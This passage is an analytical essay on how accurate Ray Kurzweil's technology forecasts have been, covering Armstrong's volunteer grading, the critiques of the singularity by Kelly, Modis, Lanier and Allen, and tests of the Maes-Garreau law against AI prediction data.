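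Kurzweil's prediction about self-driving cars was that "intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel", while local roads were still mostly conventional. No such network of roads existed in 2009. Rennie had only Kurzweil's totals, so he couldn't tell whether Kurzweil had graded this prediction as nearly correct, treated it as a joke or left it out. Kurzweil told *Newsweek* that he was off by a few years, but he was wrong about more than the date, because developers of self-driving cars put the sensors and computing in the car rather than in the road.

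Other grades in the report are hard to defend on any reading. Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and marks this correct partly because people carry devices in their shirt pockets. One of his examples is a travel jacket with 18 pockets. He also marks as correct his prediction that people would combine idle computers over the internet into virtual supercomputers with the capacity of a human brain, which he puts at 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second). The most powerful such network, Folding@home, ran at 3.874 petaflops, less than a fifth of that.

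### Whether being a few years late counts

Kurzweil's best argument concerns the 12 predictions that he calls essentially correct. He says his critics claim that his predictions are off by decades or centuries, or will never come true, not that they are off by a few years. In a film he made, an AI character called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029, so Kurzweil loses his bet with Kapor, but she passes in 2033. Kurzweil asks whose vision of the future was correct.

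Anissimov and Rennie were checking what Kurzweil had said about 2009. He would clearly have been closer to the truth than someone who said "never", but that doesn't make his dates right. A few years also matter more in a short forecast. Counting from 1999, a prediction for 2009 that comes true in 2012 takes 30% longer than he said, while a delay from 2029 to 2033 adds only 13%.

Kurzweil replies that his book specified predictions by decade, so readers shouldn't hold him to a single year. That would be reasonable if he applied it to successes and failures alike, but it would also mean that no one could test his predictions for 2009 and 2019 more precisely than by decade. Such loose dating fits poorly with his reason for forecasting. He says he began studying trends to time his own projects, because most inventors fail through bad timing. Rennie pointed out that anyone who had relied on Kurzweil's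 dates to start a business in speech translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble.

The size of a miss also depends on how one measures it. Kurzweil predicted that a top supercomputer would reach 20 petaflops by 2009. IBM's Roadrunner reached just over 1, so Lyons saw an error of nearly twentyfold. But a factor of 20 is a little more than four doublings, and IBM had already announced a 20-petaflop machine for 2012, so Kurzweil saw an error of about three years. For a forecast based on exponential growth, the delay is the fairer measure, because the forecaster's theory is about how long each doubling takes. Measuring the delay doesn't help with a prediction such as intelligent roads, which didn't follow from a steady trend.

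### Armstrong's volunteer raters

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to get the predictions graded independently of both Kurzweil and his critics. He began by choosing ten of the predictions for 2009 at random and grading them himself. He judged five true to some extent and four false to some extent, and couldn't classify the last.

Even ten predictions say something about a claim of 86%. Let *p* be the chance that any one of Kurzweil's predictions is true, and assume at the start that every value of *p* is equally likely. After five successes and four failures, the probability of each value is proportional to

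*p*⁵(1 − *p*)⁴

The mean of this distribution is 6/11, or about 55%, and the chance that *p* is above 86% is less than 1%. Armstrong considered a success rate of over 50% excellent for a decade that included the September 11 attacks and a major recession. But the calculation assumes that the predictions are independent and depends on one person's judgement.

Armstrong therefore recruited other raters through LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and through a Reddit forum on futurology. Eighteen people volunteered and nine submitted grades, according to his companion post to *Assessing Kurzweil*. He gave each rater the 172 statements in a different random order, so that people who stopped early would not all have graded the same ones. The raters marked each statement as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false.

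Armstrong (2013) reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* that 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One rater graded all 172 statements, but giving each rater equal weight changed the results very little. Malo Bourgon ran a separate assessment with volunteers on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good works. Their ratings were harsher, with 30% true and 57% false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

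In 2020 he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, which he divided into 105 statements. In *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong (2020) asked volunteers to judge only accuracy, however trivial a prediction seemed, and to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which had just moved most teaching and meetings online and would have made some failed predictions look true. This time 34 people returned 3,078 assessments, and 24 of them graded every statement. The results, also reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

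| Raters | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine, for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia, for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34, for 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The raters for 2019 agreed moderately well. Armstrong numbered the five grades from 1 to 5 and calculated the standard deviation of the answers to each statement. The average was 0.97, on a scale where 0 means everyone agreed, 1.4 means the answers were spread evenly, and 2 means half the raters said "true" and half said "false".

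The raters agreed unanimously on only five statements, all of which they marked false. These statements described simulated presence or touch, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so realistic that people could mistake them for someone in the room. The statement they rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second most accurate was that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption, while databases stored practically every move they made. Armstrong thought neither prediction had been obvious in 1999.

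The drop from 42% to 24% suggests that Kurzweil does worse over twenty years than over ten, although the raters and the way of dividing the text also changed. The drop doesn't show whether the missing technologies are late or he was wrong about them altogether. Armstrong proposed a way to find out. Most of the predictions for 2019 should be true by 2029 if Kurzweil is about a decade too early, or by 2039 if change takes twice as long as he expects.

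These assessments also have weaknesses. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were grading, and people who volunteer on LessWrong or a futurology forum probably already have opinions about Kurzweil. They may also not have known the facts. Someone who had never heard of NEC's display glasses could easily have marked that prediction false. A commenter on Armstrong's results called this the strongest criticism Kurzweil could make, and suggested showing the raters his evidence to see how many would change their minds. Until someone does that, part of the gap between 42% and 86% could reflect the raters' ignorance. Ignorance is unlikely to explain all of it, because Kurzweil's own evidence doesn't support several of his grades.

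### What a fair score needs

Raters would ideally not know who made a prediction, though anyone who has read Kurzweil might recognise his style. Another commenter proposed a control for people's tendency to accept vague statements. One group of raters would see "this technology is common" and another would see "this technology is not common". If 60% of the first group and 55% of the second agreed, the total would be 115%, and the 15 points above 100% would reflect the raters' tendency to agree. Horoscopes and psychic readings benefit from this tendency, and so would a forecaster who made vague predictions.

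A score also means little without a baseline. Armstrong wrote that even 30% was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how he had calculated chance, the answer was that it was a subjective impression. One way to adjust for easy predictions is to measure how much of the possible improvement over a simple forecaster someone achieves:

skill = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Kurzweil's 42% gives him a skill of 36% if people who expected little change would have got 10% of the statements right, but only 3% if they would have got 40% right. Nobody knows which baseline is closer to the truth. Readers of Armstrong's posts suggested comparing Kurzweil with a book of predictions from 1998, or asking ordinary people which of his next predictions they agreed with. One remembered marking agreement or disagreement in the margins of the 1999 book as a high school student, which would have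 provided a useful baseline, but the copy didn't turn up. Thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing with one, as another reader noted, so tests of agreement would undervalue Kurzweil's work.

Rennie tried to supply a historical baseline. In his 1990 book, Kurzweil predicted portable computers with wireless access to international networks of libraries and databases, and his admirers often cite this as foreseeing the public internet. Rennie replied that the French government had begun giving telephone subscribers free terminals in 1981, and that by 1987 people used almost three million of them to look up numbers and talk to strangers. About 750,000 Americans subscribed to online services that year. This makes the prediction less original, but many people in 1987 still doubted that online services would catch on in the United States. Armstrong refused to mark down predictions for being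 unoriginal. He argued that events always look obvious afterwards, and that an earlier source counts for little unless we know how many people believed it.

Finally, many predictions stand or fall together. Forecasting the continuation of Moore's law for laptops, supercomputers and phones looks like three predictions, but a single trend can make all of them true. There is a standard formula for how much information such a list contains. If *n* predictions have an average correlation of *ρ* with one another, they are worth about

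*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, Kurzweil's 147 predictions would be worth about nine. The margin of error on a score of 86%, measured as one standard error, would then be about 11 percentage points instead of 3. The 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real correlation. Dependence can count against Kurzweil as well. The five statements about simulated presence and touch that every rater marked false in 2020 largely repeat one mistaken expectation about virtual reality.

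A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by numbering the predictions and fixing the grading rules in advance. The roboticist Rodney Brooks came closer to this when he published a dated list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and began grading it every year (Brooks, 2019, *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*). He still grades himself, but he can't change the number of predictions after seeing which ones came true.

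Kurzweil could reasonably object to being judged by these lists. He considers the exponential graphs his most important predictions, and a forecast about jewellery or school computers depends on what people choose to buy as well as on the price of computing. But the types of prediction he gets wrong do matter for his 2045 forecasts. A commenter who had followed his record thought that he overestimated changes in hardware and biology and did much better on software. For 2019, Kurzweil had wrongly expected chips made of carbon nanotubes but correctly expected massively parallel neural networks to be in wide use. The commenter's view was an impression rather than a count, but if it is correct, it supports his forecast of human-level AI by 2029 more than his forecast that tiny robots will connect human brains to computers by 2045.

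## Kelly, Modis and Allen against Kurzweil's mechanism

Kevin Kelly, Theodore Modis and Paul Allen criticized the theory behind Kurzweil's predictions, while Rennie and Armstrong checked the predictions one by one. Kelly argued that an exponential curve can't single out a date. Modis argued that exponential growth always ends, and Allen argued that faster computers won't produce the software a mind needs. Kurzweil replied to each of the three in print.

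### Kelly and the shape of an exponential

Kelly, a technology writer, accepted that technology is speeding up. But in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), he denied that the acceleration points to any particular year. On a chart with ordinary axes, exponential growth seems to shoot upwards just before the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is.

Suppose something doubles every year, and someone draws a chart of it that ends in 2026. The line is at half its final height in 2025, 3% in 2021 and 0.1% in 2016. From that chart, 2016 looks like part of a long flat stretch before anything happened. But a chart drawn in 2016 would have put 2016 at the top, 2015 at half the height and 2011 at 3%, so 2016 would have looked like the moment of take-off. The formula gives the same result. If growth starts from any year *s* and continues for *t* years,

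*x*(*s* + *t*) / *x*(*s*) = e^(*rt*)

The starting year drops out, so the next *t* years look the same from every point on the curve. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh later pointed out that even the exponential shape depends on the choice of scale. If people measured intelligence by its logarithm, exponential growth in intelligence would be a straight line.

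Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is "not a discrete event". But he said the singularity metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, where nothing is infinite, so he considered Kelly's discussion of infinity irrelevant.

Kurzweil's better argument was that smooth growth can have abrupt effects once it reaches a level that matters. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three years. Both are three doublings and look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later growth added 70 million nodes rather than 70,000, and it changed how ordinary people lived.

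That is correct, and Kelly's argument doesn't refute it. But it makes the date depend on which level matters, and Kurzweil's billionfold threshold for 2045 is hard to justify. Kurzweil had already rejected infinite growth in his 2005 book, so his reply to Kelly didn't revise his position. Kelly refuted a claim that Kurzweil hadn't made, but he also showed how much the date depends on that threshold.

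The event horizon is also an awkward metaphor for Kurzweil, because in standard physics a traveller crossing the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special. Kelly thought the same would be true of the singularity, and that people would recognise the change only afterwards. He imagined cave dwellers around a fire, one of whom excitedly announces that they are all talking, while the others have no idea what he means. Kurzweil said that the growth would be "explosive and transformative" but didn't discuss whether the people living through it would notice a break.

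Kelly and Kurzweil also argued about one of Kurzweil's charts, which shows major events in the history of life and technology. Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal one measures years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum had extended the chart's line to the present, so the singularity seemed to be happening already. Kelly concluded that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same chart in 1800, would have found a singularity in 1800. Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", and he was right, because the present is infinitely far to the right on such an axis. A line extended far enough will therefore always seem to end in the present, whenever the chart is drawn.

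Modis had compiled a list of such milestones, which Kurzweil also plotted in his book, and it can be used for a rough check of the Franklin example. From the first cities onwards, the gaps between milestones are 6,093, 2,470, 997, 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years. On average, each gap is about half the one before. If that continues, the remaining gaps add up to the length of the most recent one. Someone using this list in 1800 would have known the first five gaps, ending with the industrial revolution in about 1777, and would have expected the gaps to shrink to zero 316 years after it, in 2093. Someone using the whole list in 2000 would have expected this in about 2040.

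Kelly went too far here, because gaps that keep halving are a form of hyperbolic growth, which points to a specific date that need not be the present. But Franklin wouldn't have used a list drawn up in 2000. He would probably have included more events from his own century, which would have moved the date closer to his own time. Modis has the same worry about his own data. Someone told him he should have included Facebook, and he admits that people's fading memory of distant events could explain the entire pattern.

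Kelly also doubted that people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant, but it can't make a mind smarter than its own. Kelly distinguished minds that can only imagine another intelligence, minds that can copy themselves, and minds that can make a mind smart enough to make an even smarter one. People assume they are in the last group. Kurzweil answered that only a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information separate humans from their primate ancestors, and that people, unlike chimpanzees, have begun to model their own brains. But modelling a brain is evidence only that people might copy one, not that they could start a series of ever-smarter minds.

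### Modis and the ceiling

Modis (2012) argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that all natural growth follows the logistic equation, and that what looks exponential is just the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a fenced field, for example, multiply quickly while grass is plentiful and slowly once it runs short.

The difficulty is that nobody can see the ceiling from the early part. Let *p* be the share of the ceiling that an S-curve has reached. The matching exponential is then higher than the S-curve by a fraction

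*p* / (1 − *p*)

At 1% of the ceiling the two differ by 1%, at 10% by 11%, and at 13% by 15%, which Modis considers enough that nobody could confuse them. At the halfway point the exponential is twice as high. (Modis describes these numbers as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the S-curve's current level.)

Suppose a technology has doubled every two years and stands at 1 today. The table compares growth with no ceiling, with a ceiling of 100 and with a ceiling of a million.

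| Years from today | No ceiling | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.00098 | 0.00099 | 0.00098 |
| −10 | 0.0313 | 0.0316 | 0.0313 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 91 | 1,023 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 100 | about 512,000 |

Up to today the three histories agree to within about 1%. Twenty years from now they differ by a factor of eleven, and forty years from now by a factor of ten thousand. An exponential that fits the past perfectly is therefore no evidence against a ceiling, and an S-curve that fits equally well can't be used to locate one.

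Modis knows this. He fitted an S-curve to two thousand years of world population and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. When he used data from 1900 to 2009 instead, the curve was already flattening out. (He also says that the long curve is 23% complete, which can't be right, since six billion people are only about 0.3% of 1.75 trillion.)

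Modis relies on an extra assumption to locate the ceiling for computing. Kurzweil had written that information technologies were approaching the "knee" of their curves, where growth begins to have explosive effects. Modis argues that nothing has a serious impact on society before it reaches about a tenth of its final size. He compares this to a tree, which rabbits can eat while it is below a tenth of its full height. He puts the knee of US oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport and total production stood at 7% of its ceiling. He puts the knee at 12.5% for Moore's law, because Gordon Moore expected at most three more doublings, and at 8% for world population. He concludes that if computing is at its knee, it can grow only another seven to fourteen times.

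This is weak evidence for such a precise limit. Modis admits that where to put the knee is subjective, and the calculation for Moore's law takes its ceiling from Moore's own forecast. The limit also did badly on the measure Kurzweil prefers. In Kurzweil's later figures, computing power per dollar doubles about every sixteen months, which comes to roughly 300-fold growth between 2012 and 2023, far more than fourteen-fold. However, those figures are Kurzweil's own, and Modis had counted transistors per chip rather than computing power per dollar.

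A low ceiling might not prevent a singularity. Modis's chapter appeared with short replies from Vinge and Kurzweil in *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection that Eden, Moor and colleagues edited. Vinge wrote that the critical question is how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires. If it requires five times what people have now, a ceiling at ten times the current level would still allow it.

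In his reply, Kurzweil accused Modis of attacking a "straw man" and quoted passages from his 2005 book to show that his law of accelerating returns already allowed for S-curves. He also objected that several of Modis's examples, namely economic output, car deaths, AIDS cases and population, are not information technologies. He argued that the number of internet users is bound to stop growing when everyone is online, and that the number of transistors on a chip reflects only one part of one technology. He said the proper measure is calculations per second per dollar, which had not slowed down.

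Kurzweil was right that most of these examples are little evidence about computing. But his complaint about internet users is hard to reconcile with his reply to Kelly, where his main example was the number of nodes on the internet. Modis also had a reason to choose economic output. Kurzweil had plotted US output in his book and called it exponential because it correlated closely with an exponential curve. Modis answered that a steep line and a nearly flat one also correlate perfectly with each other. On a test that measures how far the data lie from each curve, the S-curve fitted about three times better than the exponential.

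Modis's more serious argument was that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves, but both series came to an end. If computing works the same way, new technologies will keep replacing old ones for a while and then bring smaller and smaller gains. Kurzweil dismissed this argument as "not relevant to the discussion", but it is relevant, because his whole defence is that one technology will keep replacing another.

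Kurzweil offers something like an answer later in the same reply, where he says that the physical limits on computing allow "trillions fold improvement yet to go". Judging by the numbers, the disagreement is about timing, though he never describes it that way. A trillionfold improvement takes 40 doublings, or about 53 years at sixteen months each, so counting from 2012 it would continue well past 2045. Modis's seven- to fourteenfold improvement takes three or four doublings, or about five years at the same pace, though it would take longer as growth slowed.

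However, the physics sets only an upper limit. Engineering difficulties or costs could stop growth far below it, and the trillions don't rule that out. Modis expected demand to run out first, as it had for faster cars and thinner pocket calculators, so he predicted that computing would fall at least 25 orders of magnitude short of the 10⁵⁰ operations per second he attributed to Kurzweil. But that would still allow up to 10²⁵ operations per second, a billion times what Kurzweil thinks a human brain can do, so it wouldn't rule out very powerful machines.

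Modis's own forecasts have had mixed results. He extended the trend in his list of milestones in two ways. The exponential version put the next milestones in 2009 and 2015, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The S-curve version put the next two in 2033 and 2078. Infinite change did not occur, so the exponential version failed. That doesn't count directly against Kurzweil, who forecast from computing power and had told Kelly that his own charts of historical milestones showed only that change had accelerated.

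Modis's forecast for internet use was wrong. In a 2005 article, and again in the 2012 chapter, he argued that the rush to get online was over. He said US use had already reached its ceiling of 72% of the population, but it later rose to about 92%. He also expected use to level off not far above 67% in the European Union, and to rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% in ten years in the rest of the world.

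His forecast allowed for later growth, because he expected about a decade of slow growth and then a new S-curve. If that is what happened in the United States, he was partly right, but growth only paused at 72%. It would then have resumed because a new S-curve took over as the old one levelled off, which is how Kurzweil says technology progresses.

### Lanier and the trouble with software

Unlike Kelly and Modis, Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, concentrated on software, which Kurzweil regards as the controversial half of his forecast. In his 2000 essay "One Half a Manifesto", Lanier argued that processors and memory were improving exponentially but the quality of software was not. He called software "brittle", meaning that a small fault or change can break the whole program, and he thought it "essentially impossible" to make computers do complex tasks reliably. He also complained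 that computers responded to a key press more slowly than they had fifteen years earlier.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, told Jaron Lanier to try getting some work done on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that new software seemed slow because people kept wanting it to do more, and that complex programs already landed aircraft and monitored hospital patients with very few failures. He also said that a $5,000 speech recognition program in 1985 recognized 1,000 words and needed three hours of training, while a $50 program in 2001 recognized 100,000 words and needed five minutes.

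Kurzweil also estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, compared with about one year for the price-performance of processors. He said teams of three or four people could now do in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years before. His estimate counters the claim that software had stood still, but it also shows how big a problem slow software progress was for his forecast. Between 2001 and 2030, the year he expected the software for human-level AI, productivity would double fewer than five times and grow about 28-fold. The price-performance of processors, doubling every year, would grow more than 500 million-fold.

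In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil cited a different measure that showed much faster progress. It came from a report by the US president's science advisers about a standard production-planning problem. A computer would have needed 82 years to solve the problem in 1988, but only about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000, which meant the algorithms had doubled in speed every year. However, the planners knew exactly what a correct answer was and only needed to find it faster, while nobody in 2003 could have given an equally precise description of human intelligence.

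Kurzweil's main answer to Lanier was his plan to copy the software from the brain. He thought it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. His best example was the work of Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. Watts's software could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier speech recognition systems couldn't do. Kurzweil also mentioned neural networks and other self-organising methods, which can become more complex without becoming more brittle, but said they were not an easy shortcut to intelligence.

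Kurzweil said Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", meaning that people immersed in the difficulties of one project tend to underestimate what their whole field will achieve. That may be true of some engineers, but a reason why someone might be wrong doesn't show that he is. Lanier had asked how anyone would write the software, and Kurzweil's answer depended on progress in brain science.

### Allen and Greaves and the complexity brake

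Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves questioned that progress ten years later in *MIT Technology Review*. They agreed that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to be "a very long time coming". To meet Kurzweil's schedule, Allen and Greaves (2011) wrote in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, scientists would need a "massive acceleration" in their understanding of every part of the human brain. AI Impacts, in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, breaks the argument into steps, which come to roughly this:

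1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. They are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045. They have barely begun, and neuroscience advances through irregular discoveries rather than at an exponential rate.
4. They are unlikely to duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a perfect scan is useless without knowing how the parts behave.
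5. They are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research is far from that goal and isn't speeding up exponentially either.
6. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to go further, and their theories become more complicated. A discovery about the brain often reveals a new layer that nobody knew they had to explain. The brake applies to all three ways of getting the software. Allen and Greaves compared duplicating a brain to simulating a bird's flight, for which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough without knowing how everything works together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeated the comparison.

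The argument is valid if step 2 covers every possibility, and it probably does, because "build something equivalent from scratch" is so broad. The evidence is weaker. AI Impacts found that Allen gave too little support for his claims about the pace of research, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed with him. Allen and Greaves said that progress is slow and that there is far to go, but they measured neither the speed nor the distance, so they didn't settle whether the singularity will arrive by 2045.

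Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti came closer to a measurable version in *Singularity Hypotheses*. They treat intelligence as a collection of separate abilities. Research steadily closes the gap between machines and a fully intelligent standard in each one, but it also uncovers new abilities that machines will need. In a simplified version of their model, let *N* be the number of abilities researchers know about, growing at a rate *g*, and let each gap close at a rate *c*. The total gap *D* then settles into the pattern

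*D* = *N* × *g* / (*g* + *c*)

If the number of known abilities grows by 4% a year, and the remaining gap in each shrinks by 4% a year, the total gap stays at half of *N* and also grows by 4% a year. Closing each gap faster makes the total smaller but doesn't stop it from growing. When Plebe and Perconti assumed that later discoveries matter less and become rarer, the total stayed near its starting level throughout the century they simulated.

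The pessimism follows from the assumptions, since a list of problems that keeps growing will never be finished. But the argument makes the disagreement clearer. The brake can keep holding back progress only if researchers often discover new problems and rarely solve many of them with one method. Plebe and Perconti admitted that a new approach sometimes helps with many problems at once, and their main example was early work on neural networks.

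### Kurzweil's reply to Allen

Kurzweil (2011) began *Kurzweil responds* by complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. Allen and Greaves had borrowed the book's title for their article but cited only his 2001 essay. Kurzweil had written the book specifically to answer earlier criticisms of this kind.

The complaint was reasonable, since critics should address the fullest version of an argument. But whether Allen had read the book does not affect whether neuroscience is progressing fast enough. Kurzweil used almost the same opening against Modis a year later, although Modis had reviewed the book for a journal.

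Kurzweil's more substantial answer, which he had already given to Lanier and Kelly, was that the genome contains the design of the brain, so the design can't hold more information than the genome. The human genome is about 800 million bytes, but much of it is repetition. In 2001 Kurzweil put the useful part at 23 million bytes, smaller than Microsoft Word, and in his reply to Kelly he gave a range of 30 to 100 million. The brain's 100 trillion connections contain far more information. Kurzweil explains the difference by saying that the genome sets up processes that begin partly at random and then organise themselves as a person learns from the world.

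This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that engineers would have to specify every connection by hand, but a weak one to Allen and Greaves, because a short description can still be very hard to understand. The rules of Go fit on a page, but programmers needed decades to produce a program that could beat the best players. A genome also needs a living cell to read it and a body to grow in, and biologists would have to understand those too before they could work out a brain from its genes. Allen and Greaves had claimed only that the brain was too complicated to understand by 2045, and the size of the genome is very little help in predicting how long that will take.

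Within days of the article, Lincoln Cannon gave a simpler answer. He argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that the singularity doesn't require understanding, because scanning lets people simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had anticipated this argument in step 4, where they said that a scan is no use without knowing how the parts behave. Their claim seems right about scanning brains. But Cannon had challenged an assumption the other two sides largely shared, that someone had to understand intelligence before a machine could have it.

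### Trained neural networks

The AI systems that followed are mostly large neural networks, and neither side's preferred route led to them. Engineers write a training program that shows a network a huge set of examples and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its answers improve. They choose the network's design and the examples, but they don't write the rules it ends up using. Researchers still can't fully explain how a large network arrives at its answers.

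In Allen and Greaves's terms, this is building from scratch, which they thought in step 5 was unlikely to advance quickly. That step has held up worst, because the same basic method has, without a science of cognition, produced systems that converse, translate and write computer programs. Their conclusion about 2045 could still be right, since it depends on what counts as human-level AI and on whether progress continues. The complexity brake may well be slowing neuroscience, but it supports that conclusion much less than it seemed to in 2011, because AI researchers found a way to make progress without solving neuroscience first.

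Kurzweil's account of how the singularity would come about has not held up well either. He told Kelly in May 2006 that scientists would work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". Twenty years later, nobody has working models of all those regions. The big improvement in speech recognition did not come from Watts's models of hearing, which had been Kurzweil's best example in that field. Walsh attributes the advances of the 2010s in speech, vision and language mainly to larger data sets and deeper networks. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun as saying that earlier networks hadn't broken records in speech recognition because they "were not big enough".

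That supports Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust" that solves every problem. He was right that power alone isn't enough, but neural networks turned out to need a great deal of it. Kurzweil's genome argument also seems to describe neural networks better than it justifies expecting a finished map of the brain, because a fairly short program can produce a very complicated system if most of the information comes from learning.

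Lanier's complaint about brittle software applies less well to these systems than to the programs he described. A trained network can usually handle a misspelt word or an unfamiliar accent. It can also make confident-sounding errors of kinds its developers didn't foresee, so reliability is still a problem, though not quite the one Lanier described.

Walsh used the complexity brake to make a more limited argument, which the success of neural networks doesn't refute. In 2016 he expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that they would then improve themselves at a runaway pace. He argued that being good at a task is different from being good at learning, and that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If every generation of AI improves by only half as much as the one before, Yudkowsky's chain reaction dies out and intelligence at most doubles. His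 evidence was that deep learning had got better at recognising speech and objects but not at improving deep learning, which still took human ingenuity. He wrote that before language models could program, so the evidence is out of date. But improvements may still get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

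## The charge of wishful thinking and religion

Kelly, Modis and Allen disputed how a singularity would come about. Other critics have asked why people believe in one, and their usual answer is that believers don't want to die. Machines much more intelligent than people might cure ageing, or copy human minds into computers, which enthusiasts call uploading. Anyone who hopes for that has a motive to believe it will come soon enough to benefit them.

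### The Maes-Garreau law

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her male colleagues were very interested in uploading. In 1993 she gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria. Rodney Brooks, who had worked with her at MIT, described the talk ten years later in *Flesh and Machines*, in a passage that Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints. According to Brooks, Maes looked for everyone who had publicly predicted uploading and found that each person's predicted date matched the year they would turn seventy.

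This evidence is thin because nobody can check how many predictions Maes found or how closely they matched. She didn't write up the talk or keep the data, and the Ars Electronica festival's archive lists only one text by her for that year, which has a different title, "Building Artificial Creatures".

Kevin Kelly turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it affected predictions about other technologies too. The "point" is the last date a prediction can come true while the person who made it is alive. Kelly's law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within" it.

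This is a weaker claim than the one Maes made. A 25-year-old who expects uploading in ten years fits Kelly's law, but not a pattern in which people expect it just before they die. Kelly also collected predictions of the singularity and found that half the forecasters expected it within their lifetimes, if he assumed that they would live to 100. Half is less than "most", even with this generous assumption. Kurzweil, for example, turned 70 in 2018 and would be 97 in 2045. His date supports the law on Kelly's assumption, but it is 27 years later than the pattern Maes described would suggest.

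Kelly's second explanation doesn't involve wishful thinking. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death, so they tend to place any future they can imagine before it. He also admitted that he shared the hope of living long enough to reach the singularity and then living forever.

### Testing the law

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law on a much larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Armstrong also organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, and Sotala was at the Singularity Institute. Two researchers there, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

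Few of the 95 predictions named a year with a 50% chance attached, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range and the median answer from a survey. If a prediction was only for partial AI or superintelligent AI, he used its date without adjustment. He had to use his judgement on phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that his method could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

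Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. They concluded that the law was false.

Their test is a little strict, since a date ten years before someone's death would also suit a person who hoped to be saved. Figures that Sotala posted in the comments on *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's earlier post about the data, allow a looser test. They show how far 37 people's predicted dates fell from their expected deaths, usually assuming a life of 80 years. Twelve of the dates fall in the year of expected death or the twenty years before it, and nine in the twenty years after. If dates were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this favourable to the law would occur by chance about a third of the time.

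Kelly's weaker version also gets little support from the data. Sotala could work out whether AI would arrive in the forecaster's lifetime for 65 predictions, and it would in 31 of them. When he kept only each person's first prediction, the count was 19 out of 46.

AI Impacts checked the law in another way. Its researchers removed duplicates, survey results and doubtful entries from the dataset and added a few predictions of their own, for a total of 65. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years to AI.

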